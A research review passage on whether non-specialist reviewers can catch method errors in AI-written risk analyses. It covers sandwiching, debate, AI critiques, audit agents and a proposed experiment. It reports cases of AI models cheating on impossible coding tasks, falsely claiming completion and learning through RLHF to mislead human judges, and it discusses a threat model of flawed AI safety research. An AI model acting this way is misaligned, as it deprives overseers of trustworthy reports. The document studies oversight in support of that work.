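Bishop and McDaid's figure is especially useful because their students worked alone. The researchers combined the individual results of every possible trio and counted the separate errors each trio had corrected. Poor teamwork therefore cannot explain why the trios fell short of 93%, which happened because the students overlooked many of the same errors.

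Adding reviewers still helped in all three cases, and in Panko's experiment the gain came from the errors that individuals found hardest. This suggests choosing reviewers who are likely to miss different things. For the hospital analysis, a statistician and someone from the purchasing department, who would know who supplies the software, would probably find more errors than two statisticians.

### What a pass is worth

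People who commission a risk analysis usually want to know whether they can rely on a report that has passed review. That depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of reports that were flawed to begin with. As another illustration with invented rates, suppose that 30 of 100 reports contain a serious method error, and that reviewers flag 40% of the flawed reports and 20% of the sound ones.

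| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Sound reports | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 74 reports that pass, 18 (24%) are still flawed, compared with 30% of all reports before review, so a pass is only slightly reassuring. A flag is not conclusive either, because more than half of the flagged reports are sound, and somebody will spend time defending them. If the reviewers flagged 80% of the flawed reports without raising more false alarms, only 6 of the 62 reports that passed would be flawed, or about 10%.

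Reviewers cannot get the same benefit just by being more suspicious. If they flagged 40% of the sound reports and 40% of the flawed ones, 30% of the reports that passed would be flawed, the same share as before review.

### From medical papers to risk analyses

Like domain-adjacent reviewers, many of the *BMJ* reviewers were reading outside their own fields. The test papers concerned medical records and communication, although Schroter and colleagues chose these topics because they matter in every branch of medicine. But randomised trials are among the most familiar designs in medicine, and many *BMJ* reviewers probably knew how they commonly go wrong. A toxicologist reading a hierarchical model, or a policy analyst reading a simulation, knows less about how those methods fail. Such reviewers would probably find fewer than 29% of the method errors that only a specialist would recognise.

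It is less clear how much a general course in statistics would help. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared 306 reviewers' backgrounds with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews and found that formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict higher ratings. An earlier study by van Rooyen and colleagues, in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, found higher ratings among reviewers trained in statistics or epidemiology, but the difference was only a quarter of a standard deviation. Both studies relied on editors' ratings, which may not track the number of errors found.

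The domain-adjacent reviewer may do better than the *BMJ* figures suggest on errors that depend on facts about the world, such as the shared supplier. A reviewer inside an organisation can also ask questions and request the code, whereas the *BMJ* reviewers had only the paper.

Reviewers are also more likely to become suspicious of a paper with more errors. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each of nine major errors, they would find at least one 95% of the time. Real reviewers did so less often, but most still recommended rejection, so their verdicts were better than their detection rates. The hospital summary has only one serious error. A reviewer with a 29% chance of finding it will miss it 71% of the time, and nothing else in the report will prompt a second look.

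Journal reviewers can also usually assume that somebody has already checked the paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that every system of publication relies on authors to check their work first, and that this step is missing when AI agents produce more than one person can read. The reviewer is then the first person to check the report, and more of the reports may be flawed. If half of the 100 reports in the example contained a serious error, the same reviewers would pass 70 reports, including 30 flawed ones.

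## Are errors in fluent AI writing harder to catch?

There are good reasons to think errors in fluent AI writing are harder to catch, but nobody has tested this on risk analyses. The evidence comes from other kinds of AI output, and several of the experiments used models that are now old.

### Five reasons errors might escape

The fullest version of the argument comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. The agents' work would feed into a risk analysis that estimates the probability that the new system is covertly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is too low, a company could release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they expect reviewers to miss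 serious errors, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

| Reason | How errors would escape | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval | Models learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the ones people miss remain | One disputed experiment on small models |
| Unfamiliar mistakes | Agents go wrong in ways that people don't, so reviewers don't look for them | Examples only |
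| Shared errors | Agents built on the same model make the same mistakes | Some, from studies of AI analysts and AI reviewers |
| Volume | Agents produce more than people can read carefully | Good evidence of more output, little on missed errors |
| Arguments people can't follow | Future systems may rely on concepts that no human reviewer understands | None yet |

They acknowledge that human research contains errors too, and that many errors in current AI work are fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but not that it escapes review, since the developers caught it.

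An agent might make a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming the file for a secret test of another model "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to that model. But people also make many of the known errors of AI research assistants, such as copying a figure from the wrong run or treating p = 0.05 as a sharp boundary. A reviewer with experience of human work would know to look for those.

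The evidence on shared errors is mixed. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, agents running on the same model tended to choose the same measures. Different models overlap less, at least as reviewers. The best AI system found 71 of the 100 errors Litvak planted, but all the systems together found 93.

Shared errors matter most when somebody combines many results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails, even if each paper is otherwise sound. Similarly, ten reports that find the hospital fund adequate provide little more evidence than one if they all treat the outages as independent.

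Comparing reports two at a time won't always reveal such a link. If two people each toss a coin and a third notes whether the coins match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers makes the links simpler, but the result then depends on the agent's choice.

### Does training on approval make errors more convincing?

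Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to get high predicted ratings. If the raters cannot recognise a kind of error, this training does not discourage it.

Errors can become harder to catch while the reports improve. Suppose 100 reports contain ten slips and ten dependence errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the slips but only 10% of the dependence errors. They find ten of the 20 errors. If training then removes each type of error at the rate reviewers catch it, one slip and nine dependence errors remain, and reviewers find about two of those ten. The detection rate falls from 50% to 18%, but the number of errors reviewers miss also falls, from ten to about eight.

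The result would be worse if training also made wrong answers more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

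Training the models on feedback raised human judges' approval of their outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the outputs more correct. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted more of the wrong answers after training. On the reading task, the share they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so laziness does not explain the rise. One of these programs passed every test that a judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The program written before training for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but was easier to recognise as wrong.

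In an ICLR blog post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found serious faults in its reading experiment. The reward model never received the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. The model being trained received only the opening, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they gave both models the full story and made other changes, including a switch to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not use human judges. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

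After this rebuttal, Wen and colleagues' percentages are a poor guide to commercial models. Still, a reward model without access to the story can reward only what sounds right, much like a person who rates risk analyses without knowing that the hospitals share a supplier. The comparison fails for the model in training, because an AI research assistant often has the information it needs to get the answer right. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, so the danger depends on how well developers can check the work they reward.

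### Length, confidence and polish

Readers tend to trust longer answers more, even when the extra text doesn't help them judge whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people AI answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They measured how often a person gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which readers could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

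In a further experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations and more confident wording both raised people's trust. But at telling right answers from wrong ones, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", so the reasoning did not help them.

Readers did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements improved. That would help when the model's confidence is low, but not when it is confident in a mistaken assumption. An assistant that overlooked a shared supplier, for example, would have no reason to express doubt about the hospital fund.

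The participants were members of the public, most of them without expertise in the questions, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that people judging AI answers relied heavily on the answers' length, formality and number of citations.

Specialist reviewers seem harder to impress. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) up to June 2024, using a program to detect AI-assisted writing in the abstracts. Among papers written without AI, those in more complex language were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely. Reviewers' scores at a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

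So elaborate prose did not simply fool these reviewers. They may have recognised weak work or disliked the style, but the study did not measure whether they found errors. The study does support the point about volume. After authors began to use AI, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, relative to similar authors who did not use it. Authors who adopt AI may differ in other ways, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

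### People checking an agent's work

Showing reviewers how an agent reached its answer may make them more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent searched the web and logged its steps and screenshots.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

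The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, which may explain some of that gap. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the process looked reasonable.

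The researchers then built an interface around the requirements and assumptions, linked to the full log, and compared it with the original.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People made 48 judgements with each interface, so the difference in accuracy is only two judgements. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. They only rejected two fewer correct answers with it. The estimates are very uncertain with so few participants, but the rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers is a bad sign.

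The design may explain part of it. The researchers marked requirements as met based on the agent's own account, so a false statement in the log showed up as a green tick. A risk report with a checklist written by the same assistant could have this problem too. Participants could also use the web to redo the task, which may have helped them with both interfaces, but a policy analyst usually can't rebuild a simulation of cyberattacks in five minutes.

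*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of teaching videos, reports a more encouraging result. Twelve people with teaching experience scored videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. They told the participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had altered some scores.

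The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors, and with 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They disagreed with 29% of the errors two points off and 55% of those four points off. But they changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right.

This was often sensible. The experts had already scored the videos without the AI, so an expert who rejected a wrong AI score had good reason to keep their own. Someone reviewing a risk analysis usually has no estimate of their own to use instead, and any AI figure they leave unchanged goes to the committee.

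The planted errors were also easier to check than many method errors, because Dong and colleagues excluded any that required knowledge from outside the video. That rule would exclude an error that can be caught only by knowing that the hospitals share a supplier.

### What makes AI work easier to check

AI work also has advantages for a reviewer. An assistant can easily keep all its code, data and logs, whereas the organisers of the European risk exercise of 1988 to 1990 could not trace in enough detail why the human teams disagreed. A reviewer who suspects a shared supplier can ask the assistant to add one to the hospital simulation and rerun it within minutes, while a consultant might charge for another week of work. People may also find it easier to ask a machine a twentieth basic question than to ask a senior colleague.

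The value of an AI's full logs and its answers to questions depends on how the reviewer uses them. Participants in studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the full logs long and tiring to read. Further questions may only produce more explanation, which in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues raised people's trust in the AI without improving their judgement. Asking for a new calculation seems more useful, because the result can contradict the original report.

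### The missing comparison

No study has put the same method error into a human-written and an AI-written risk analysis and counted how many reviewers find it in each. The nearest comparison uses false news. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023), ten members of the public judged whether news items were true just by reading them. They identified 40.7% of the false items written by people, 38.4% of such items after ChatGPT had paraphrased them, and 24.2% when ChatGPT had been asked to make them more convincing in a serious and calm style.

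AI wording alone therefore made little difference, but an instruction to persuade made a large one. The figures cover only false items, so they don't show how often the same people would have doubted true ones. A reviewer can also do more than read a risk analysis. But companies want their reports to sound serious and calm, and an assistant may write that way without being asked.

Planting the same error in AI-written and human-written reports would show whether the error is harder to catch in AI prose. It would not test the main claim of Bowkis and colleagues, that AI systems make different errors from people, of kinds that reviewers tend to miss. To test that, researchers would have to give people and AI assistants the same risk questions, have specialists search the reports for naturally occurring errors, and then see how many of those errors ordinary reviewers find.

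## Can reviewers without the specialist skill supervise an AI analyst?

People often answer hard questions better with an AI model's help than alone, but few experiments have shown that non-specialists can reliably catch the model's mistakes. Most of these experiments also used questions with a known right answer, which a risk analysis rarely has.

### Sandwiching

To test whether people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, researchers need someone who can tell when the supervision has failed. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed using tasks on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. This approach is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

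*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes how a full study would run. The non-experts question, instruct or retrain the model until they are confident that it does the task well. They cannot ask the experts for help or use anything the experts have written. The experts then judge the result and compare it with what the model achieves under their own supervision. If the non-experts fall short, the researchers repeat the process with another method of supervision. The researchers want a method that works the first time, so that people can use it when no expert can check the result.

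In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a model to give only sound medical advice. At the hospital network, the finance committee would supervise the assistant's analysis, and specialists in risk modelling would score it afterwards.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version at the AI company Anthropic, in which ten people answered multiple-choice questions. Five worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other five worked on QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a model and another 100 alone.

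| | MMLU (exams) | QuALITY (stories) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model's help closed a little over half of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and nearly two thirds of it on QuALITY. Models have improved so much since 2022 that they would probably match the experts on these questions, which would make the questions unsuitable for a sandwiching experiment, since that requires a model less capable than the experts.

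The experiment relaxed Cotra's proposal. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, unlike anyone supervising a real analysis, but their scores barely improved with practice. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant on each question set because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. This kept the model's ability between that of the participants and that of the experts, but made it harder to see cases in which the model's help adds nothing.

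Participants also became too confident on the exam questions. With the model's help, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose only to 75%. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. On the story questions, individual confidence matched accuracy much better. One likely reason is that participants could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story, but had nothing to check an exam answer against.

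### Catching mistakes or copying answers

A person and a model together can score higher than either one alone, even if the person never catches a mistake. For example, someone who knows half the answers and copies the rest from a model that gets 60% of those right will score 80%.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suspect that this explains part of the 2022 result. They reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model about an exam question were less likely to get it right. That fits a simple rule in which participants copied the model's answer only when they didn't know the answer themselves, but it could also mean that people talked longer about harder questions. The rule explains less about the story questions, where participants had little prior knowledge.

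Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which such a rule would not help much. In the first, 192 people answered two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's answers were right on three of the four questions each person saw. Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both options did better on the questions the model got wrong, but no better overall.

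The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. Its 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They saw GPT-4's answer first and knew that it was usually right but not always. They scored 74%, again about the same as the model. Those who also received a list of points to research that GPT-4 had written scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of these points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

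Doing their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what we already believe. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that starting without the AI is better, but seeing its answers gave no clear advantage here.

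### Two models against one

Another approach is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge picks one. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend against an equally able opponent. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In most studies, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

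*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises comparisons of debate and consultancy by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024). Judges were more accurate with debate in all three, although Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges instead of people. When people questioned a single consultant, they made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

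However, consultancy is a weak baseline. A real assistant is usually right more than half the time, so a reviewer who trusts it does better than one who trusts a consultant in these experiments. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with a modern model that argued for the answer it had chosen.

Two newer studies of debate used human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges in that study started with a false belief about the topic.

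| Study | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies and consultancy did not. But judges in the study by Carro and colleagues chose between two statements, so an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

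A debater's style can also sway the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used longer arguments, more jargon, logical fallacies or repeated reminders of its opening facts. These changes shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The study included only altered debates that also swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may mislead people less.

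These judges lacked information or familiarity with a topic, which is a smaller handicap than not understanding the method at all. In two small pilots, researchers tried debate with five people who could not program. The judges had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus argued for each. The researchers dropped the project because the models argued badly for wrong answers on easy questions and made too many mistakes on both sides of hard ones. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about whether debate can help judges who don't understand the method.

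A full debate may also be more than a reviewer needs. Elasky (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI judges on code and logic problems. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using any of these methods in production.

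### Finding the actual error

There is some evidence that written critiques help people too. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critique. Summaries are fairly easy to check against the original text, though. In a fact-checking study that Zhang and colleagues cite, AI explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

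A test on harder material needs documents in which experts have already marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* provides five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. A person or model has to say whether each solution is correct and, if it is flawed, identify the error.

Identifying what is wrong with an argument can be much harder than deciding whether to accept it. In one test, programmers read arguments about whether a piece of code worked. They correctly accepted or rejected 92% of the arguments, but their explanations of what was wrong with the flawed ones matched the reference explanation only 60% of the time. For arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasoning, the match rate fell to 26%. Some of the mismatches may be legitimate disagreements, since even experts often described different problems. But a reviewer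 who finds a report's conclusion plausible may have the same trouble noticing that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

Lojban was the only subject in which human experts clearly beat all five models tested in 2025. An expert classified 92% of sentences correctly and identified the error in 87% of the flawed ones. In the other subjects with a human comparison, the best models generally did about as well as the experts or better. The newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so the Lojban gap may have closed since. Sandwiching becomes harder to use as such gaps close, because researchers need experts who can recognise the model's mistakes.

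### Business professionals reading AI analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people closer to domain-adjacent reviewers. They asked marketing and sales professionals with no background in programming or data science to find flaws in eight AI-written analyses of sales data. Participants read a plain-language account of the methods and results. The instructions warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and the best performers earned a bonus.

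All ten people in the first survey missed some of the serious flaws, and they were better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones. In one task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. In another, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although they worked in marketing and needed no statistics to see it.

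A second survey showed 18 people the AI's work as separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing analysis in this form noticed the single price. When the page also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine did. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, but the groups were too small to be sure.

This study used Llama 3.1, which is now old. Virk, Liu and the participants identified the flaws by reading the AI's analyses. No flaws were planted, so some of those identified may be defensible choices. For example, they criticised the AI for considering only levels of advertising that the company had used before. An analyst could defend that limit, because the data contain no evidence about other levels.

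In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), twenty participants reviewed an AI-written plan for a data analysis and the notebook of code and results that followed. The researchers had planted eight defects in these documents. In one, the analysis excluded people who had not adopted a product. In another, it treated any correlation above 0.3 as a finding and then described it as cause and effect. These defects resemble the method errors in a risk analysis, but the task did not involve estimating rare harms.

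### Why a risk analysis is harder

Multiple-choice questions and debates show people what is in dispute. Someone who must choose between two suspects knows that at least one accusation is wrong. The finance committee sees only one figure, 0.26%, so somebody first has to suspect a problem.

There may also be no answer key. Nobody can look up the true chance of exhausting the hospital fund, so researchers can score a reviewer only on whether they recognise an unsound method. Experts can judge the work instead. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, applies sandwiching to written software requirements and has experts evaluate the documents. But experts may disagree about methods. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the statistically trained reviewers agreed only weakly on which analyses had a major error.

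The hardest case is an unstated assumption. Zhang and colleagues work out mathematically when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim that the reviewer could not have produced. One of their examples is a conference schedule. Suppose it must meet 20 requirements and breaks one. A reviewer who checks five requirements at random has a 25% chance of finding the problem, and one who checks all 20 without mistakes will find it. This works because every requirement is listed. A list of the hospital summary's stated assumptions might contain the number of hospitals, the 5% rate and the size of the fund. A reviewer could check each of these correctly and still miss the shared supplier.

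AI reviewers can overlook omissions too, as they did in Litvak's test. A critic or an opposing debater could still help a lot by mentioning the supplier, because someone in the hospital's purchasing department could confirm this without knowing any statistics. But if both debaters treat the outages as independent, they won't debate that assumption.

### The experiment nobody has run

Nobody seems to have planted method errors in AI-written risk analyses and measured how many of them domain-adjacent reviewers find. Apart from the studies of AI data analyses, the closest work is an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which tests whether an AI auditor helps machine-learning researchers find errors in an agent's paper, but those reviewers were specialists in the paper's field.

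To fill this gap, researchers could start with risk reports written by an AI assistant and have specialists correct them until the specialists find no more method errors. They would then make a flawed version of each report by introducing one error, rerunning the code and having the assistant rewrite the text to fit the new numbers. The flawed version of the hospital report would leave out the shared supplier. Both versions would come with the same supplier contracts, so a careful reviewer could discover that the hospitals share one. Each report should have only one error, because several would make reviewers suspicious.

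Each reviewer would read six flawed reports and six sound ones, without knowing how many were flawed and without seeing both reports from any pair. The reviewers would come from three groups: specialists in the method, domain-adjacent reviewers, and educated people who know neither the subject nor the method. The specialists' results would serve as the upper benchmark. If domain-adjacent reviewers found 30% of the errors unaided and 50% with some audit practice, and specialists found 70%, the practice would have closed half the gap between the domain-adjacent reviewers and the specialists. The third group's results would show how much subject knowledge contributes on its own.

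Within each group, the researchers would randomly assign people to different audit practices. Everyone would get the report, code and data. Some would review them in the usual way, some would also get an independent AI critique, and others could ask the assistant for new calculations. All practices should have the same time limit. Otherwise, one might look better only because people spent longer on it.

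The study would also need at least three specialists to establish which reports are sound. They should have had no part in writing the reports, and each should work independently with the full code and data. They would confirm that each planted error changes the answer enough to matter and that the matching report without it has no serious error. They would also judge any unexpected objections. The researchers should separately analyse the reports on which the specialists disagree. Dropping those reports would leave only clear-cut errors, which are probably easier to catch than the ones reviewers meet at work.

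Reviewers would get credit for catching an error only if they identified it in writing, as in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. The false alarm rate would be the share of sound reports they rejected. Dong and colleagues offer a way to combine missed errors and false alarms in one measure. In their study of teaching videos, 77% of the time experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct AI score, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers could ask reviewers how much they trust each report, then calculate how often a flawed report gets less trust than a sound one. A practice that only made reviewers suspicious of every report would not improve that figure.

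### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 50%. They accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and want 80% power to detect a real rise. If every judgement about a planted error were independent, the number needed in each arm would be

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₂−p₁)²,

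where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, this gives 93 judgements per arm.

A reviewer's six judgements are not independent, because a reviewer who catches one error is more likely to catch the next. If the correlation between them is 0.2, which is a guess, the researchers need 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2 times as many judgements as they would if the judgements were independent. That makes 186 judgements, or 31 reviewers, per arm. If the correlation is 0.4, each arm needs 47 reviewers.

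| Detection rate rises from 30% to | Judgements per arm, if independent | Reviewers per arm, six errors each, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 356 | 119 |
| 50% | 93 | 31 |
| 60% | 42 | 14 |

Giving each reviewer more reports only modestly reduces the number of reviewers needed. With 12 flawed reports each instead of six, an arm would still need 25 reviewers. Even with an unlimited number of reports, it would need 19.

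If each report took an hour, two arms of 31 domain-adjacent reviewers would spend 744 hours reviewing 12 reports each. To compare two practices with ordinary review, the researchers should use a stricter threshold for significance, since making two comparisons raises the risk of a false positive. Halving the threshold from 5% to 2.5% raises the number to 38 reviewers per arm, or 114 across the three arms. Repeating the full comparison in all three skill groups would take 342 people. It would take fewer people to test the practices only on domain-adjacent reviewers and have smaller groups of specialists and lay readers review the reports in the usual way.

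Even then, the study could miss a moderate rise in false alarms. With 31 reviewers per arm, each reading six sound reports, and the same correlation, it would have 80% power to detect a rise from 20% to about 39%. It would miss a rise from 20% to 30% about two times in three. Researchers who consider false alarms as serious as missed errors would need a larger study.

They would also need a variety of errors. If all reviewers saw the same six, a practice might succeed only because it suited those six. With 24 pairs of reports shared among the reviewers, each planted error would get about eight judgements per arm. That is too few to draw conclusions about any single error, but enough to show whether a practice helps with many kinds of error or only a few.

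## Do AI tools help to find the errors?

AI tools help reviewers most when a report contradicts its own code, data or logs. They are less reliable at recognising a method that does not suit the question, and they often object to sound work. The experiments used models ranging from GPT-4 in early 2024 to models released in 2026, so some of the discouraging results are probably out of date.

### Teams with and without ChatGPT

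In the largest experiment on people working with AI, ChatGPT did not help them catch errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few of the results, look for coding errors and suggest further checks. About a third of the teams worked without AI, a third could use ChatGPT as they liked, and a third had to let ChatGPT lead. Members of the AI-led teams agreed to pass everything through ChatGPT and not read the paper, code or data themselves.

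| | Without AI | With ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Share of known errors missed | 78% | 82% | 93% |

A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly defined outcome variable. The last row is calculated from the overall average and the adjusted differences between groups that Brodeur and colleagues report.

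Teams that used ChatGPT were not clearly better or worse at reproducing the results than teams without AI, but they found fewer than half as many major errors. A team can reproduce results without noticing that the method is wrong, because the task mostly involves running the original code and comparing the output with the paper.

Despite this gap, the experiment is better evidence that ChatGPT didn't help than that it did harm. The number of major errors found varied widely among the teams without AI, and those using Stata, one of the two statistics programs in the experiment, did much better than everyone else. On errors that the organisers already knew about, the teams without AI did only four percentage points better, which could easily be due to chance. Teams also had little reason to try hard, since every participant became a co-author whatever the result, and some of those with ChatGPT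 may have left the searching to it. Teams raised about 0.7 false alarms each on average, and the differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its 37% reproduction rate is a poor guide to current agents, which can run and repair code on their own. Gao and Xiao's agents reproduced the original results of all ten management papers they examined.

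### An audit agent with the full record

Reviewers with AI help did far better in an experiment reported in *DiscoveryAgent*. The system's agents carry out research projects and save everything they do, including the code, data, logs and intermediate results behind the final report. Audit agents, which take no part in the research, can search this record, answer questions about it and rerun analyses.

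To test the audit agents, the developers had the system write a paper about predicting how mutations affect proteins. They altered the paper so that it misrepresented the code or logs in several places, then gave eight reviewers an hour each to find errors. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the research record and an audit agent.

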